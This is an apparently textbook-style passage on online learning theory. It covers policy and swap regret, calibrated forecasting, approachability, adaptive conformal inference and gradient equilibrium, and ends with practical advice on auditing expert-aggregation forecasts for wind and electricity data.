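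Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, settled the exact rate for losses fixed in advance. When T is large compared with N, it is

N^(1/3) T^(2/3) / ln^(2/3)(2 + T/N).

Simple blocks are therefore not optimal. For two actions and a million rounds, the logarithmic factor is about 5.6, ignoring constants. Gan's procedure switches up to four times per block, at random moments, and compares average losses before and after each switch over windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds. Observations close to the switch get the most weight because they fall in every window. The learner also makes short "detours" to a newly drawn action, more often after a large loss. If large losses tend to persist, the detours lower the expected loss by just enough to offset the extra variance from holding an action for a whole block.

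### Rates for different environments

The table gives the best possible growth of policy regret, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of actions.

| Environment | Learner sees all losses | Learner sees only its own loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores past decisions | √T | √T |
| Charges for switching | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Remembers m ≥ 1 rounds | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Remembers everything | T | T |

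Losses that depend in a general way on the previous action are thus harder for the learner than a switching cost, even when it sees all losses, meaning the loss of each possible current action given the actual past. An adversary can make this information nearly useless. In *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, Feng and Loh (2018) take a problem with switching costs and set the loss in round t to the loss of the learner's previous action in round t − 1, plus the charge if the learner switches. The learner sees a loss for every current action, but these losses differ only by the known charge, so it learns just one number, as with partial feedback.

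The T^(2/3) rate for bounded memory is a worst case. *Online Learning for Loss Functions with Memory and Applications to Statistical Arbitrage* (2013) gives conditions on the losses under which the learner can achieve √T regret, and uses its method to build mean-reverting portfolios.

### When the two regrets conflict

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows that it can be impossible for a learner to have both low policy regret and low ordinary regret, even though policy regret looks like the stricter standard. A slightly altered version of the paper's example has two actions, A and B, and a loss that depends on the current action and the two before it.

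- If the last two actions were the same, repeating them loses 0.4 and changing loses 0.
- If the last two actions were different, every action loses 1.

Always playing A loses 0.4 per round. Each change saves 0.4 at once but costs a loss of 1 in the next round, so a learner with small policy regret can change only rarely. One of the two actions then accounts for at most half of its rounds. Slipped into the other rounds, that action would have lost almost nothing instead of 0.4, so ordinary regret is at least about 0.2 per round. No way of playing keeps both regrets small. (The sketch by Arora, Dinitz and colleagues has 1/2 in place of 0.4. With that value, the sequence A, A, B, B, … would lose 1/2 per round on average and have neither kind of regret.)

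An opponent with its own interests has no reason to behave like this. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues study repeated games between two players who both use procedures with low ordinary regret. They call a procedure *stable* if changing the last m moves it has seen hardly alters its probabilities. For exponential weights and Exp3, the total change over the game is of order m√T. Against a stable opponent, a player's policy regret is at most its ordinary regret plus a multiple of that total change. The shop's rival is not stable, because one change in the shop's price reverses the rival's next price.

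The result depends on a narrower definition of policy regret, which replaces only the learner's last m actions. This makes no difference when the environment's reaction depends only on the last m rounds, but a learning opponent reacts to the whole game. Suppose action A loses 0 and action B loses 0.25, and the opponent has a hostile reply that adds 0.5 to either loss. The opponent prefers this reply against A but not against B. The learner settles on A, the opponent learns the hostile reply, and the learner then loses 0.5 per round. If the learner had committed to B from the start, the opponent would have learned not to use that reply, and the learner would have lost 0.25 per round. The narrower definition doesn't capture this difference because an opponent using exponential weights barely changes its strategy in m rounds.

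### A fixed rule of response

The T^(2/3) rate applies when the losses can change arbitrarily over time. Learning is faster if the environment reacts by a fixed rule. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) studies games played in episodes of several steps. A hidden state changes with both players' actions, and each player sees only signals of it. The opponent chooses its policy for each episode by applying a fixed rule to the learner's last m policies.

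Two further assumptions make the rule learnable. A small change in the learner's policy, as the opponent perceives it, must cause only a small change in the opponent's response. The learner's observations over a few steps must also reveal any difference between two candidate models of the game. The learner can then achieve policy regret of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The procedure keeps a set of models that fit the data so far, picks the most favourable one and plays the best policy for it throughout an epoch. Each epoch may be twice as long as the one before, but it ends early if the data contradict the model. If none ends early, a million episodes take only 20 epochs, compared with the 10,000 blocks used above. The opponent's adjustment to new policies therefore adds a term that grows only in proportion to m ln T.

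Arora also proves a lower bound of order √(dT), where d measures how many different policies the learner may have to try before it can predict the results of the rest. This bound holds even if the opponent never reacts and the observations reveal the state, so the √T comes from learning the game rather than from the opponent's memory.

### Choosing the measure

The choice between ordinary regret and policy regret depends on whether the learner's past decisions affect today's losses. A small investor's trades do not move prices, so ordinary regret is appropriate, as it is for weather forecasts. If the investor pays a commission on each trade, the total loss should include it. A fund large enough to move the market needs policy regret, and it must judge how long prices take to recover after it trades.

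Policy regret still compares the learner only with actions played throughout, which can be a poor standard. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (Malik, Li and Singh, 2022) gives an example with two actions, each of which loses 1 if the learner also played it in the previous round and 0 otherwise. Playing either action in all T rounds loses T − 1 but has no policy regret, while alternating loses nothing. Workers who tire, or viewers who get bored with one kind of film, can produce losses like this. Malik and colleagues therefore compare the learner with every possible sequence of actions. Low regret against this standard is impossible for arbitrary losses, but if an action's average loss depends only on how often the learner chose it in the last m rounds, they achieve regret of order mN√T, up to logarithmic factors.

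A guarantee may be useless if the record is too short. Suppose a business makes one decision a day among ten options, and the effects last a week, so m = 7. Keeping each of the two main terms of the block bound below 0.01 per day requires about 11,500 blocks of 700 days each, or 22,000 years. Keeping each term below 0.1 still requires 22 years, assuming the business can calculate what every option would have lost. With reactions this slow, the business needs a model of how customers or competitors respond.

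## Stronger standards than the best fixed expert: swap regret and calibration

Policy regret makes the comparison stricter by letting the environment react to the comparator. Another way is to keep the outcomes fixed and compare the learner with an edited version of its own decisions, which switches to a different expert every time the learner followed a particular one. This comparison can reveal a serious mistake that ordinary regret misses.

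Suppose three experts have these losses per round over 9,000 rounds.

| Rounds | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3,000 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 3,001 to 6,000 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 6,001 to 9,000 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total loss | 3,600 | 2,400 | 6,000 |

Exponential weights with the usual learning rate loses about 2,435, so its regret against B, the best expert, is only about 35. It follows A in nearly all of the first 6,000 rounds and B in nearly all of the last 3,000. C loses nothing in those last 3,000 rounds, but it lost so much earlier that its total loss stays above B's. If the learner had followed C whenever it followed B, it would have lost about 1,090 less.

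### Internal and swap regret

Blum and Mansour (2007), in *From External to Internal Regret*, give the example "every time you bought IBM, you should have bought Microsoft instead". *Internal regret*, which Foster and Vohra introduced, is the most that one such replacement could have saved:

internal regret = max_{i,j} Σ_t p_t(i) [ℓ_t(i) − ℓ_t(j)].

*Swap regret* allows a replacement for every expert at once. A swap rule F assigns to each expert i a replacement F(i), which may be i itself, and

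swap regret = max_F Σ_t Σ_i p_t(i) [ℓ_t(i) − ℓ_t(F(i))].

With ten experts there are ten billion swap rules. Ten of them replace every expert with the same one, and the best of these gives ordinary regret, so swap regret is never smaller than ordinary regret. With N experts, swap regret is at most N times internal regret.

### One procedure for each expert

Blum and Mansour's reduction turns any procedure with low ordinary regret into one with low swap regret.

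1. Run N copies of the procedure, one for each expert. In every round, copy i proposes a distribution q_i over the experts.
2. Find a distribution p for which p(j) = Σ_i p(i) q_i(j) for every j, and draw the expert to follow from p.
3. After seeing the losses ℓ, give copy i the losses p(i)ℓ.

Copy i is used to find a good replacement for expert i. The distribution p in step 2 is the stationary distribution of a Markov chain that moves from i to j with probability q_i(j), and the learner can compute it by solving linear equations. Because p is stationary, drawing an expert from p is equivalent to drawing a copy i from p and then drawing the expert from q_i.

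Suppose there are two experts, and the copies output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7). The stationary distribution is (0.75, 0.25). If the losses are (1, 0), the first copy's loss is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 and the second's is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. The total is 0.75, which equals the learner's expected loss.

This equality holds in every round and gives the proof. Copy i's total loss exceeds Σ_t p_t(i) ℓ_t(F(i)) by at most its ordinary regret, for any replacement F(i). Adding up the copies, the learner's loss exceeds its loss under the swap rule F by at most the sum of their regrets. If the copies use exponential weights, copy i's losses in round t lie between 0 and p_t(i), so its Hoeffding term is at most ηp_t(i)/8. These terms add up to at most ηT/8, and

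swap regret ≤ (N ln N)/η + ηT/8,

which is √(TN ln N / 2) for the best η. In the three-expert example, this guarantees a swap regret of at most 122. For ten experts and 10,000 rounds the bound is 339, compared with 107 for ordinary regret.

Blum and Mansour also prove a lower bound of order √(TN) for an adaptive adversary, when the comparison uses the experts that the learner actually drew. They point out that lower losses can come with higher swap regret. Suppose losses are fair coin flips, except that each expert in turn is very slightly better than the rest for T/N rounds. Following the better expert in each stretch minimises expected loss but has swap regret of order √(TN ln N), because in every stretch some other expert turns out to have lower loss by luck. Staying with one expert throughout has swap regret of order √(T ln N).

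### Very many experts

Under this reduction, the number of rounds needed to reach a given swap regret per round grows in proportion to N ln N. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) avoids the factor N when moderate accuracy is enough. Its method takes a procedure whose ordinary regret is at most ε per round after M rounds, and runs a copy at each of d levels. A step lasts M^(d−1) rounds at the top level, M^(d−2) at the next, and so on down to a single round at the bottom. Each lower level restarts whenever the level above it takes a new step. The learner plays the average of the d levels' current distributions.

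While a level holds its distribution fixed, a swap rule can do no better than replace it with the best single expert for those rounds. The level below runs from start to finish during the same rounds and loses at most ε per round more than that expert. The possible saving at each level is therefore at most its loss minus the loss of the level below, plus ε. Adding these bounds over all d levels cancels the loss differences except for at most 1 per round. Dividing the total by d gives a swap regret of at most ε + 1/d per round after M^d rounds.

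For 10^12 experts and a target of 0.5 per round, this takes about 120 million rounds, compared with 55 trillion for the reduction with N copies. For a target of 0.1, the reduction takes about 1.4 × 10^15 rounds, while the new bound exceeds 10^50. The method is therefore useful only for huge sets of experts and rough targets. Dagan and colleagues prove that some such trade-off is unavoidable, since every learner needs a number of rounds either nearly proportional to N/ε² or exponential in a power of 1/ε. Peng and Rubinstein (2023) found the same trade-off in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*.

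The new reduction also covers infinite classes. Any class with finite Littlestone dimension has a learner whose swap regret per round goes to zero, which nobody had known before. When the decision is a single number and the losses are convex, *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) achieves a much better rate, with swap regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors.

### Response-based approachability

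If decisions are points in a d-dimensional convex set, such as portfolios or traffic flows, the set of all possible replacement rules is too large a comparison class. A common restriction is to allow only affine maps from the convex set to itself. Regret against the best of these maps is called *linear swap regret*. When the points are probability distributions over experts, it equals ordinary swap regret, because every such map is a mixture of swap rules.

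*Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple procedure for this problem, based on a 2015 method by Bernstein and Shimkin. For a decision x and a loss vector ℓ, let κ(x, ℓ) be the list of all products ℓ_i x_j together with ℓ itself. The loss of any affine replacement for x is a linear function of this list, so the average list determines the linear swap regret. The learner keeps a vector U, initially zero, and does the following in each round.

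1. Solve the zero-sum game in which the learner picks x to minimise U · κ(x, ℓ) and an imaginary opponent picks ℓ to maximise it. Call the solution x_t and ℓ\*.
2. Play x_t and observe the real loss vector ℓ_t.
3. Find b, the best decision against ℓ\*, and add κ(x_t, ℓ_t) − κ(b, ℓ\*) to U.

By the minimax theorem, U · κ(x_t, ℓ_t) is at most the value of the game, and U · κ(b, ℓ\*) is at least that value. The vector added in step 3 therefore never has a positive inner product with U, so the length of U grows only like √T, as in Blackwell's proof. No replacement rule could improve the imaginary decisions b, because each is already the best response to its ℓ\*. The κ vectors of the real and imaginary decisions differ in total by U, so the linear swap regret of the real decisions is at most a multiple of the length of U.

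This algorithm needs only best responses, whereas Blackwell's would need the closest point of the target set. After a change of coordinates that makes the decision set rounder, the bound is of order d√T. The only earlier efficient procedure for general convex sets had a bound of order d⁴√T. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that on some sets no learner can do better than order d√T once T is at least of order d⁴. However, finding the change of coordinates may take a long time.

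### Correlated equilibrium

Swap regret matters in game theory because of its link to *correlated equilibrium*. There, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately recommends to each player their part of it, and no player can gain by replacing any recommended action with another. Now let the distribution be the record of a repeated game, with each past round equally likely. A player who plays action j whenever the mediator recommends i gains, on average, what the same swap would have saved per round in the record. So if no player's swap regret exceeds R after T rounds, no deviation can gain more than R/T on average. Low ordinary regret only limits the gain from ignoring the recommendations and always playing the same action. Convergence is faster if all players use suitable procedures, such as those in *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026),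 under which swap regret grows only like ln T. But *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding an approximate correlated equilibrium is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium when each player's strategies fill a high-dimensional polytope.

### Calibration

A similar check applies to probability forecasts. A forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other forecast. The table shows a forecaster's record over 360 days.

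| Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Frequency | Expected rainy days | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 120 | 12 | 10% | 12 | 0 |
| 30% | 100 | 36 | 36% | 30 | 6 |
| 60% | 80 | 40 | 50% | 48 | 8 |
| 90% | 60 | 54 | 90% | 54 | 0 |

If n(p) is the number of days with forecast p and r(p) the number of those days with rain, then

calibration error = Σ_p |r(p) − p n(p)|.

Here it is 14, or 0.039 per day. The aim is to make the error per day vanish on every sequence of weather.

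No deterministic forecaster can guarantee calibration on every sequence, as Oakes and Dawid showed in 1985. An adversary who can compute the next forecast makes it rain only when the forecast is below 50%, so each day adds at least 1/2 to the calibration error.

### A forecaster that is calibrated on every sequence

Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated on every sequence. A year later, Foster derived the result from Blackwell's theorem. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into m equal intervals and announce only their midpoints. For each interval, keep two running totals over the days with that forecast:

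- the *excess*, which is the number of rainy days minus the number expected at the interval's upper end;
- the *shortfall*, which is the number expected at its lower end minus the number of rainy days.

These 2m totals are the components of a vector payoff, and the target is the set of vectors with no positive component. The response condition holds because a forecaster who knew the chance of rain could announce the interval that contains it. The target is therefore approachable.

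1. If some interval has neither a positive excess nor a positive shortfall, announce its midpoint.
2. Otherwise find two neighbouring intervals, the lower with a positive excess a and the higher with a positive shortfall b.
3. Announce the lower midpoint with probability b/(a + b) and the higher one with probability a/(a + b).

Step 2 always succeeds because the lowest interval can never have a shortfall and the highest can never have an excess.

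Suppose the interval from 0.3 to 0.4 has an excess of 3 and the interval from 0.4 to 0.5 has a shortfall of 1. The forecaster announces 0.35 with probability 1/4 and 0.45 with probability 3/4. If it rains, the excess rises by 0.6 when the forecast was 0.35, and the shortfall falls by 0.6 when it was 0.45. Weighting each change by the interval's current imbalance and the forecast's probability gives 3 × 0.6 × 1/4 and −1 × 0.6 × 3/4, which cancel. The weighted changes also cancel if it stays dry. Randomizing in this way defeats the attack that works on deterministic forecasters, even if the adversary knows everything except which of the two forecasts comes next.

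Because of this cancellation, the expected sum of the squares of all positive totals rises by at most 1 per round. After T rounds it is at most T, so the positive totals themselves add up to at most √(mT) on average. Announcing midpoints adds at most half an interval per round, so

expected calibration error ≤ √(mT) + T/(2m).

The best m is about T^(1/3), which gives an error of about 1.5 T^(2/3). For 10,000 days and 20 intervals, the bound is 697, or 0.07 per day. Mannor and Stoltz (2009), in *A Geometric Proof of Calibration*, extend the approachability proof to any finite number of outcomes.

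### How fast the error can shrink

The exponent 2/3 remained the best known for more than two decades. *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) proved that a slightly smaller exponent is possible, without giving its value. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, gave the first explicit value, 0.66294. Their proof shows that a forecaster exists but gives no efficient way to run it. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, constructs a forecaster whose calibration error has an unspecified exponent below 2/3 and whose total computing time is of order T^(7/2), up to a logarithmic factor.

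These improvements use a board game. The cells in a row stand for neighbouring forecast values, and each sign marks an error that the forecaster has not yet offset. A plus means that forecasts there have been too low, and a minus means that they have been too high. One player points to an empty cell. The other may remove minus signs to the left of that cell and plus signs to its right, and then places a sign in it. Removing a sign corresponds to offsetting an error. If past forecasts of 30% were too high and the chance of rain is now 50%, forecasting 30% again errs in the opposite direction and offsets the old error. The fewer signs the second player can leave on the board, the smaller the calibration error.

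Fair coin flips force an error of order √T. Qiao and Valiant raised this lower bound to T^0.528 in 2021, and the 2024 paper raised it to T^0.54389, even for outcomes fixed in advance. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, November 2026) still gave this as the best lower bound. Ignoring constants, the lower bound for 10,000 days is 150 and the upper bound is 449.

Part of the difficulty comes from treating every forecast value separately. If half the days are rainy, a constant forecast of 50% has no calibration error. Changing each forecast by a different tiny amount raises the error to about T/2, because each day then has its own forecast value. *Calibration distance* avoids this by measuring the total distance from the forecasts to the nearest perfectly calibrated sequence. A deterministic forecaster can keep this distance to at most 2√T + 1, or 201 for 10,000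 days. Ji and Gu proved that √T is the best possible order.

The adversary makes rain more likely when there has been more rain than forecast, and less likely when there has been less. To correct its accumulated error, the forecaster must then make systematically wrong forecasts, which the measure also detects. Tossing fair coins would not work, because the forecaster could offset its accumulated error with many slightly biased forecasts and incur very little penalty.

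### A calibrated forecaster may know nothing

A good calibration record doesn't prove expertise. If rainy and dry days alternate, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who predicts every day correctly. Foster and Vohra even showed that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass the calibration test on every sequence.

One reply is to combine calibration with a score. Let f(p) be the frequency of rain on days with forecast p. The total squared loss is then

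Σ_p n(p) [p − f(p)]² + Σ_p n(p) f(p) [1 − f(p)].

The first sum measures miscalibration. The second is small when the forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones. For the forecaster in the table, the sums are 1.16 and 59.24, totaling 60.4. Always announcing the overall frequency of rain, 39.4%, would have been perfectly calibrated but scored 86.0.

In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) show how to remove the first sum from another forecaster's score while keeping the second. When the other forecaster says 30%, their method announces how often it has rained so far after a 30% forecast. Learning these frequencies adds an amount to the score that grows like ln T, which may exceed the gain over a short record. For the forecaster in the table, for example, the possible gain is only 1.16 over 360 days. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026) studies how to make an existing forecaster's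 calibration error at most ε per round while raising its squared loss by at most ε² per round. This takes on the order of 1/ε³ rounds, and no method can do it in fewer.

### Forecasts for many decision makers

Calibrated forecasts are also safe to act on, whatever the decision. Suppose a decision maker with losses between 0 and 1 takes the best action for each announced probability. On the days with forecast p, that action would have been best if it had rained with frequency exactly p, so another action can be better only to the extent that the actual frequency differs from p. Summed over all days, the decision maker's swap regret is at most twice the calibration error. This bound holds for every such decision maker at once, even though the forecaster knows none of their losses.

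These users don't need full calibration. *U-calibration* requires only that each of them has low ordinary regret, meaning that acting on the forecasts is nearly as good as acting on the best constant forecast. For K possible outcomes, one sequence of forecasts can keep every user's regret to order √(KT). In *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration*, Frongillo, Luo and colleagues (2026) observe that some users could still have lower regret with other forecasts. Under squared loss, announcing the past frequency of rain has regret of order ln T, but earlier U-calibrated forecasters have regret of order √T.

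For rain forecasts, Frongillo and colleagues solve this by announcing the past frequency of rain plus random noise of order 1/√t. A user who acts whenever the forecast exceeds some threshold is following a perturbed leader, so this user's regret is of order √T. Under squared loss, the noise adds only its variance, which is of order 1/t per round and ln T in total. For more than two outcomes, their procedure draws the forecast from an ellipsoid around the past frequencies, so the noise never produces a negative probability.

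Hu and Wu's forecaster gives every user a swap regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, when there are two outcomes. This is less than the smallest calibration error that any forecaster can guarantee, so giving every user low swap regret is easier than being calibrated.

A constant forecast is a weak standard when the forecaster also sees useful data, such as air pressure. *Omniprediction* instead compares the forecasts with a class of predictors that use the data. The same forecasts must do nearly as well, for every loss in a family, as the best predictor in the class for that loss. Forecasts meet this standard if they are calibrated and their errors pass a set of statistical tests based on the class. Both properties are approachability targets, but targets that are approachable separately may not be approachable together, as with the shop's limits on waste and unmet demand. *Simultaneous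 Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) gives a sufficient condition for approaching several targets at once. With k outcomes, its method needs roughly (1/ε)^(k+1) rounds for an error of ε. For three outcomes and ε = 0.1, this is about 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants.

### Prediction intervals with guaranteed coverage

Some goals need no comparator. Suppose a forecaster gives a range each day for the next day's temperature and wants 90% of these ranges to contain the actual value. *Conformal prediction* sets the width from the errors of past forecasts, but its guarantee requires past and future errors to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Gibbs and Candès removed this requirement in 2021 with *adaptive conformal inference*, which adjusts the ranges after every outcome.

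In a simple version, the range is a point forecast plus or minus q_t, and a miss occurs when the forecast is wrong by more than q_t. Let α be the target rate of misses, here 10%, and γ a step size. The rule is

q_{t+1} = q_t + γ(1 − α) after a miss, and q_{t+1} = q_t − γα otherwise.

Suppose the point forecast is never wrong by more than L = 10 degrees and γ is 0.5. A miss then widens the margin by 0.45 degrees, and a hit narrows it by 0.05. After T days, the margin has changed by γ(M − αT), where M is the number of misses. This change is bounded because the margin falls whenever it is above 10 degrees, where misses are impossible, and rises whenever it is below zero, where every day is a miss. The number of misses therefore differs from αT by at most (L + γ)/γ, or 21. Over 10,000 days, coverage lies between 89.79% and 90.21% on every possible sequence.

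The rule is deterministic, yet no adversary can defeat it. It must balance only one running total, whereas a calibrated forecaster must balance a separate total for each forecast value.

Coverage has the same weakness as calibration. A forecaster can reach 90% coverage by announcing the widest possible interval on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth. Principato and Stoltz (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, therefore use a vector payoff that records both misses and interval length. Since a fixed set of past errors allows only finitely many interval lengths, this is a finite repeated game. Without further assumptions, no method can give a useful guarantee on length against an arbitrary opponent. Principato and Stoltz use opportunistic approachability, which keeps the coverage right on every sequence and gives shorter intervals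 if the opponent turns out to be restricted. For exchangeable data, the method recovers the usual guarantee on length.

### Gradient equilibrium

The rule for q_t is also gradient descent with a constant step size. Its loss is the *pinball loss*, which is α times the distance between q and the actual error s when the interval covers the outcome, and 1 − α times that distance when it misses. The slope of this loss with respect to q is α after a hit and α − 1 after a miss, so the average slope is zero exactly when the miss rate is α.

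Angelopoulos and co-authors turned this into a general goal in 2025. A sequence of decisions is in *gradient equilibrium* if the average of the losses' gradients, each taken at that round's decision, goes to zero. Under gradient descent with a constant step size, the sum of the gradients equals the first decision minus the latest one, divided by the step size. The average therefore goes to zero if the distance between those two decisions grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

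Lee and colleagues proved in 2026 that gradient equilibrium and approachability are equivalent, meaning that a procedure for either problem can solve the other with the same order of error. Gradient equilibrium becomes an approachability problem when the payoff vector is the negative gradient and the target is the point zero. Conversely, a procedure for gradient equilibrium can solve an approachability problem by supplying the directions in which the learner must push the average payoff. Blackwell's condition is therefore necessary and sufficient for gradient equilibrium, whereas earlier work had only a sufficient condition. Since regret minimisation and calibration are also equivalent to approachability, procedures for all four problems can be converted into one another.

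This equivalence does not extend to the results of a given sequence of decisions. Suppose the point forecast is wrong by exactly 5 degrees every day, and we compare two forecasters by their pinball loss over 10,000 days.

| Margin announced | Coverage | Total pinball loss | Regret against a constant margin of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on nine days out of ten, 0 on the tenth | 90% | 9,000 | 9,000 |
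| 5 − 1/t on day t | 0% | 8.8 | 8.8 |

The forecaster in the first row has perfect coverage and regret that grows in proportion to T. The one in the second row has almost no regret and never covers the outcome, because a margin that is very slightly too small adds little loss but still fails to cover the outcome. The gradient of a single smooth convex loss is zero exactly where the loss is minimal. But over many rounds, gradients at different decisions can cancel even when every decision is poor.

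Coverage is thus an absolute target, unlike regret, which is relative to a comparator. For forecasters who need both, Principato and Stoltz cite procedures by Ramalingam and co-authors that control both coverage and pinball-loss regret, but they note that low pinball-loss regret is hard to translate into a statement about average interval length.

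## Running and checking the procedure on real series

The regret bound for exponential weights depends only on the number of experts, the number of rounds, the learning rate and the losses. A forecaster can observe all of these, so one who records them can check afterwards whether the bound held.

1. Fix the loss function and its range. The range must cover the largest loss that could occur, which may exceed the largest one on record.
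2. List the experts and freeze the list. An expert may re-estimate its model as data arrive if the rule for doing so is part of its definition. The list should include cheap baselines, such as the last observed value and the simple average of the other forecasts. Adding the simple average to ten experts raises the bound over 10,000 rounds only from 107.3 to 109.5.
3. Choose the learning rate, using the number of rounds if it is known and a falling or self-tuning rate if it is not.
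4. Before each outcome, store the experts' forecasts, the probabilities p_t and the time. A learner who draws one expert should store the draw too.
5. When the outcome arrives, store every expert's loss and the version of the data behind it.
6. At the end, compute the regret and compare it with the bound.

### An audit over 10,000 hours

Suppose the operator of two wind farms combines ten forecasts of each farm's hourly output for 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months. The loss is the absolute error divided by the actual output, and the operator assumes this loss never exceeds 1. The operator announces the weighted average of the forecasts, using a learning rate of 0.0429.

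The regret is the sum of two parts. The *mixing gap* is the weighted average of the experts' losses minus their exponential average, summed over all rounds. AdaHedge uses the running total of this gap to set its learning rate. The *search gap* is the sum of the exponential averages minus the best expert's total loss. The proof of the regret bound shows that the search gap is at most (ln N)/η and the mixing gap is at most ηT/8. Both limits equal 53.65 here.

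| | Limit | Farm A | Farm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best expert's total loss | | 1,850.0 | 2,310.0 |
| Weighted average of the experts' losses | | 1,912.4 | 2,441.0 |
| Regret | 107.3 | 62.4 | 131.0 |
| Search cost | 53.65 | 38.1 | 46.0 |
| Mixing gap | 53.65 | 24.3 | 85.0 |

Farm A passes. Because the loss is convex, the announced forecasts lose less than the table suggests. Suppose they lost 1,871, a regret of 21, while a simple average of the ten forecasts lost 1,858. The procedure would then have met its regret guarantee but done slightly worse than the simple average.

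Farm B's regret exceeds the bound. The bound holds on every sequence of losses between 0 and 1, regardless of luck or weather, so one of its conditions must have failed. If the experts' losses in a round differ by at most 1, that round adds at most η/8, or 0.0054, to the mixing gap. The operator searches for rounds that add more than this and finds 60 hours in which the farm produced almost nothing. A forecast of 21 megawatts when the actual output is 1 has a loss of 20, far above the maximum of 1 that the bound assumes.

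Applying Hoeffding's lemma round by round gives a bound for the losses that did occur:

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + (η/8) Σ_t s_t²,

where s_t is the difference between the largest and the smallest loss in round t. With 60 rounds in which s_t is at most 20, this is at most 236, so a regret of 131 is possible. The operator should divide errors by the farm's capacity instead, which keeps every loss below 1.

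If the search cost had exceeded its limit, the stored probabilities could not be those the formula gives for the stored losses. Someone might have altered past losses, added an expert or changed the learning rate. The operator can recompute the probabilities from the losses and look for the first round in which they differ from the record. This check is useful even when the regret is below the bound, because the regret can easily stay there despite a small error in the records.

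If an operator drew one forecast at random each hour, allowing for sampling variation would raise the limit on regret to about 230 at the 95% level, so a realised regret of 131 would not be suspicious.

### Common failures and their signs

If the loss range is set too wide, the bound still holds, but the learner can fail to learn. Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues (2012), in *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts*, combined 24 forecasts of French electricity demand. Demand peaked at 93 gigawatts (GW), so the squared error of a forecast between zero and that peak could reach 8,600. The best expert's average squared error was about 0.6. With the theoretical range, the formula gives a learning rate of order 10⁻⁶, and the weights hardly move all year. If errors could not exceed 5 GW, the rate would be several hundred times higher. Weights that stay almost equal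 while the experts' losses clearly differ are a sign of this problem.

Capping extreme losses is another way to control the range. *From Many Models, One*, the macroeconomic study that supplied the earlier bound for following the leader, capped squared errors at the 99th percentile of squared differences between randomly paired past observations. In its 16 sets of experts, the cap changed the errors of following the leader and AdaHedge by at most about 6%, while decreasing-rate exponential weights did 1% to 9% worse. A cap at the 95th percentile was riskier, changing the error of following the leader by between −26% and +23%. With any cap, the regret guarantee covers only the capped losses, so a forecaster who cares about rare disasters should not cap losses.

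*Experts revised with later data* look better in a test than they could have been at the time. The sign of such revision is a stored forecast that differs from the one the expert's current code produces for the same date. *From Many Models, One* tests forecasts for 2008 to 2019 on data released in June 2021, which include revisions unavailable in 2008. In *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, Wang, Goude and Yao (2026) give their electricity models actual temperatures instead of temperature forecasts. All the methods in each study share the advantage, so it affects their absolute accuracy more than the comparison between them.

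*Experts added after the fact* break the rule that the comparison class is fixed before play. Suppose an analyst tries 1,000 rules on 10,000 past coin tosses and adds the best one to the list. That rule will have made about 162 fewer errors than average by luck alone, so the learner's regret against it can exceed the bound of 107 even though the procedure worked correctly. A sign of this mistake is an expert whose record is much better before it joined than afterwards.

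A forecaster can legitimately add experts by treating each new one as inactive until it joins. Devaine and colleagues describe a rule that freezes the weights of inactive experts and shifts weight only among the active ones. Its regret against each expert, counted only over the rounds when that expert is active, satisfies the usual bound, with N counting every expert that ever joins. *Online Aggregation of Unbounded Losses Using Shifting Experts with Confidence* (2018) lets experts fade in and out. In a test on hourly demand in one distribution network, fading was more accurate than switching experts on and off.

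*Delayed outcomes* make the weights out of date. The French utility EDF had to issue forecasts at noon for the next 48 half-hours, so Devaine and colleagues updated the weights once a day. Treating each day as a single round with a loss of up to 48 multiplies the regret bound by √48, or about 6.9, which would raise it from 107 to 743 in the ten-expert example. A test that ignores the delay is too optimistic. Comparing the time of each forecast with the publication time of the latest outcome its weights use shows whether a test has this problem.

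*A learning rate tuned in hindsight* also makes the results look too good. On the French data, the fixed-share procedure had a root mean squared error of 0.632 GW with the best constant parameters in hindsight and 0.658 GW when it chose them as it ran. Devaine and colleagues found that many earlier field studies reported only the best parameters in hindsight, or results for several values without choosing between them. They instead run many versions in parallel and use whichever has the lowest loss so far. If the best learning rate is at the edge of the grid, they extend the grid. This has no theoretical guarantee, but it worked well on their data.

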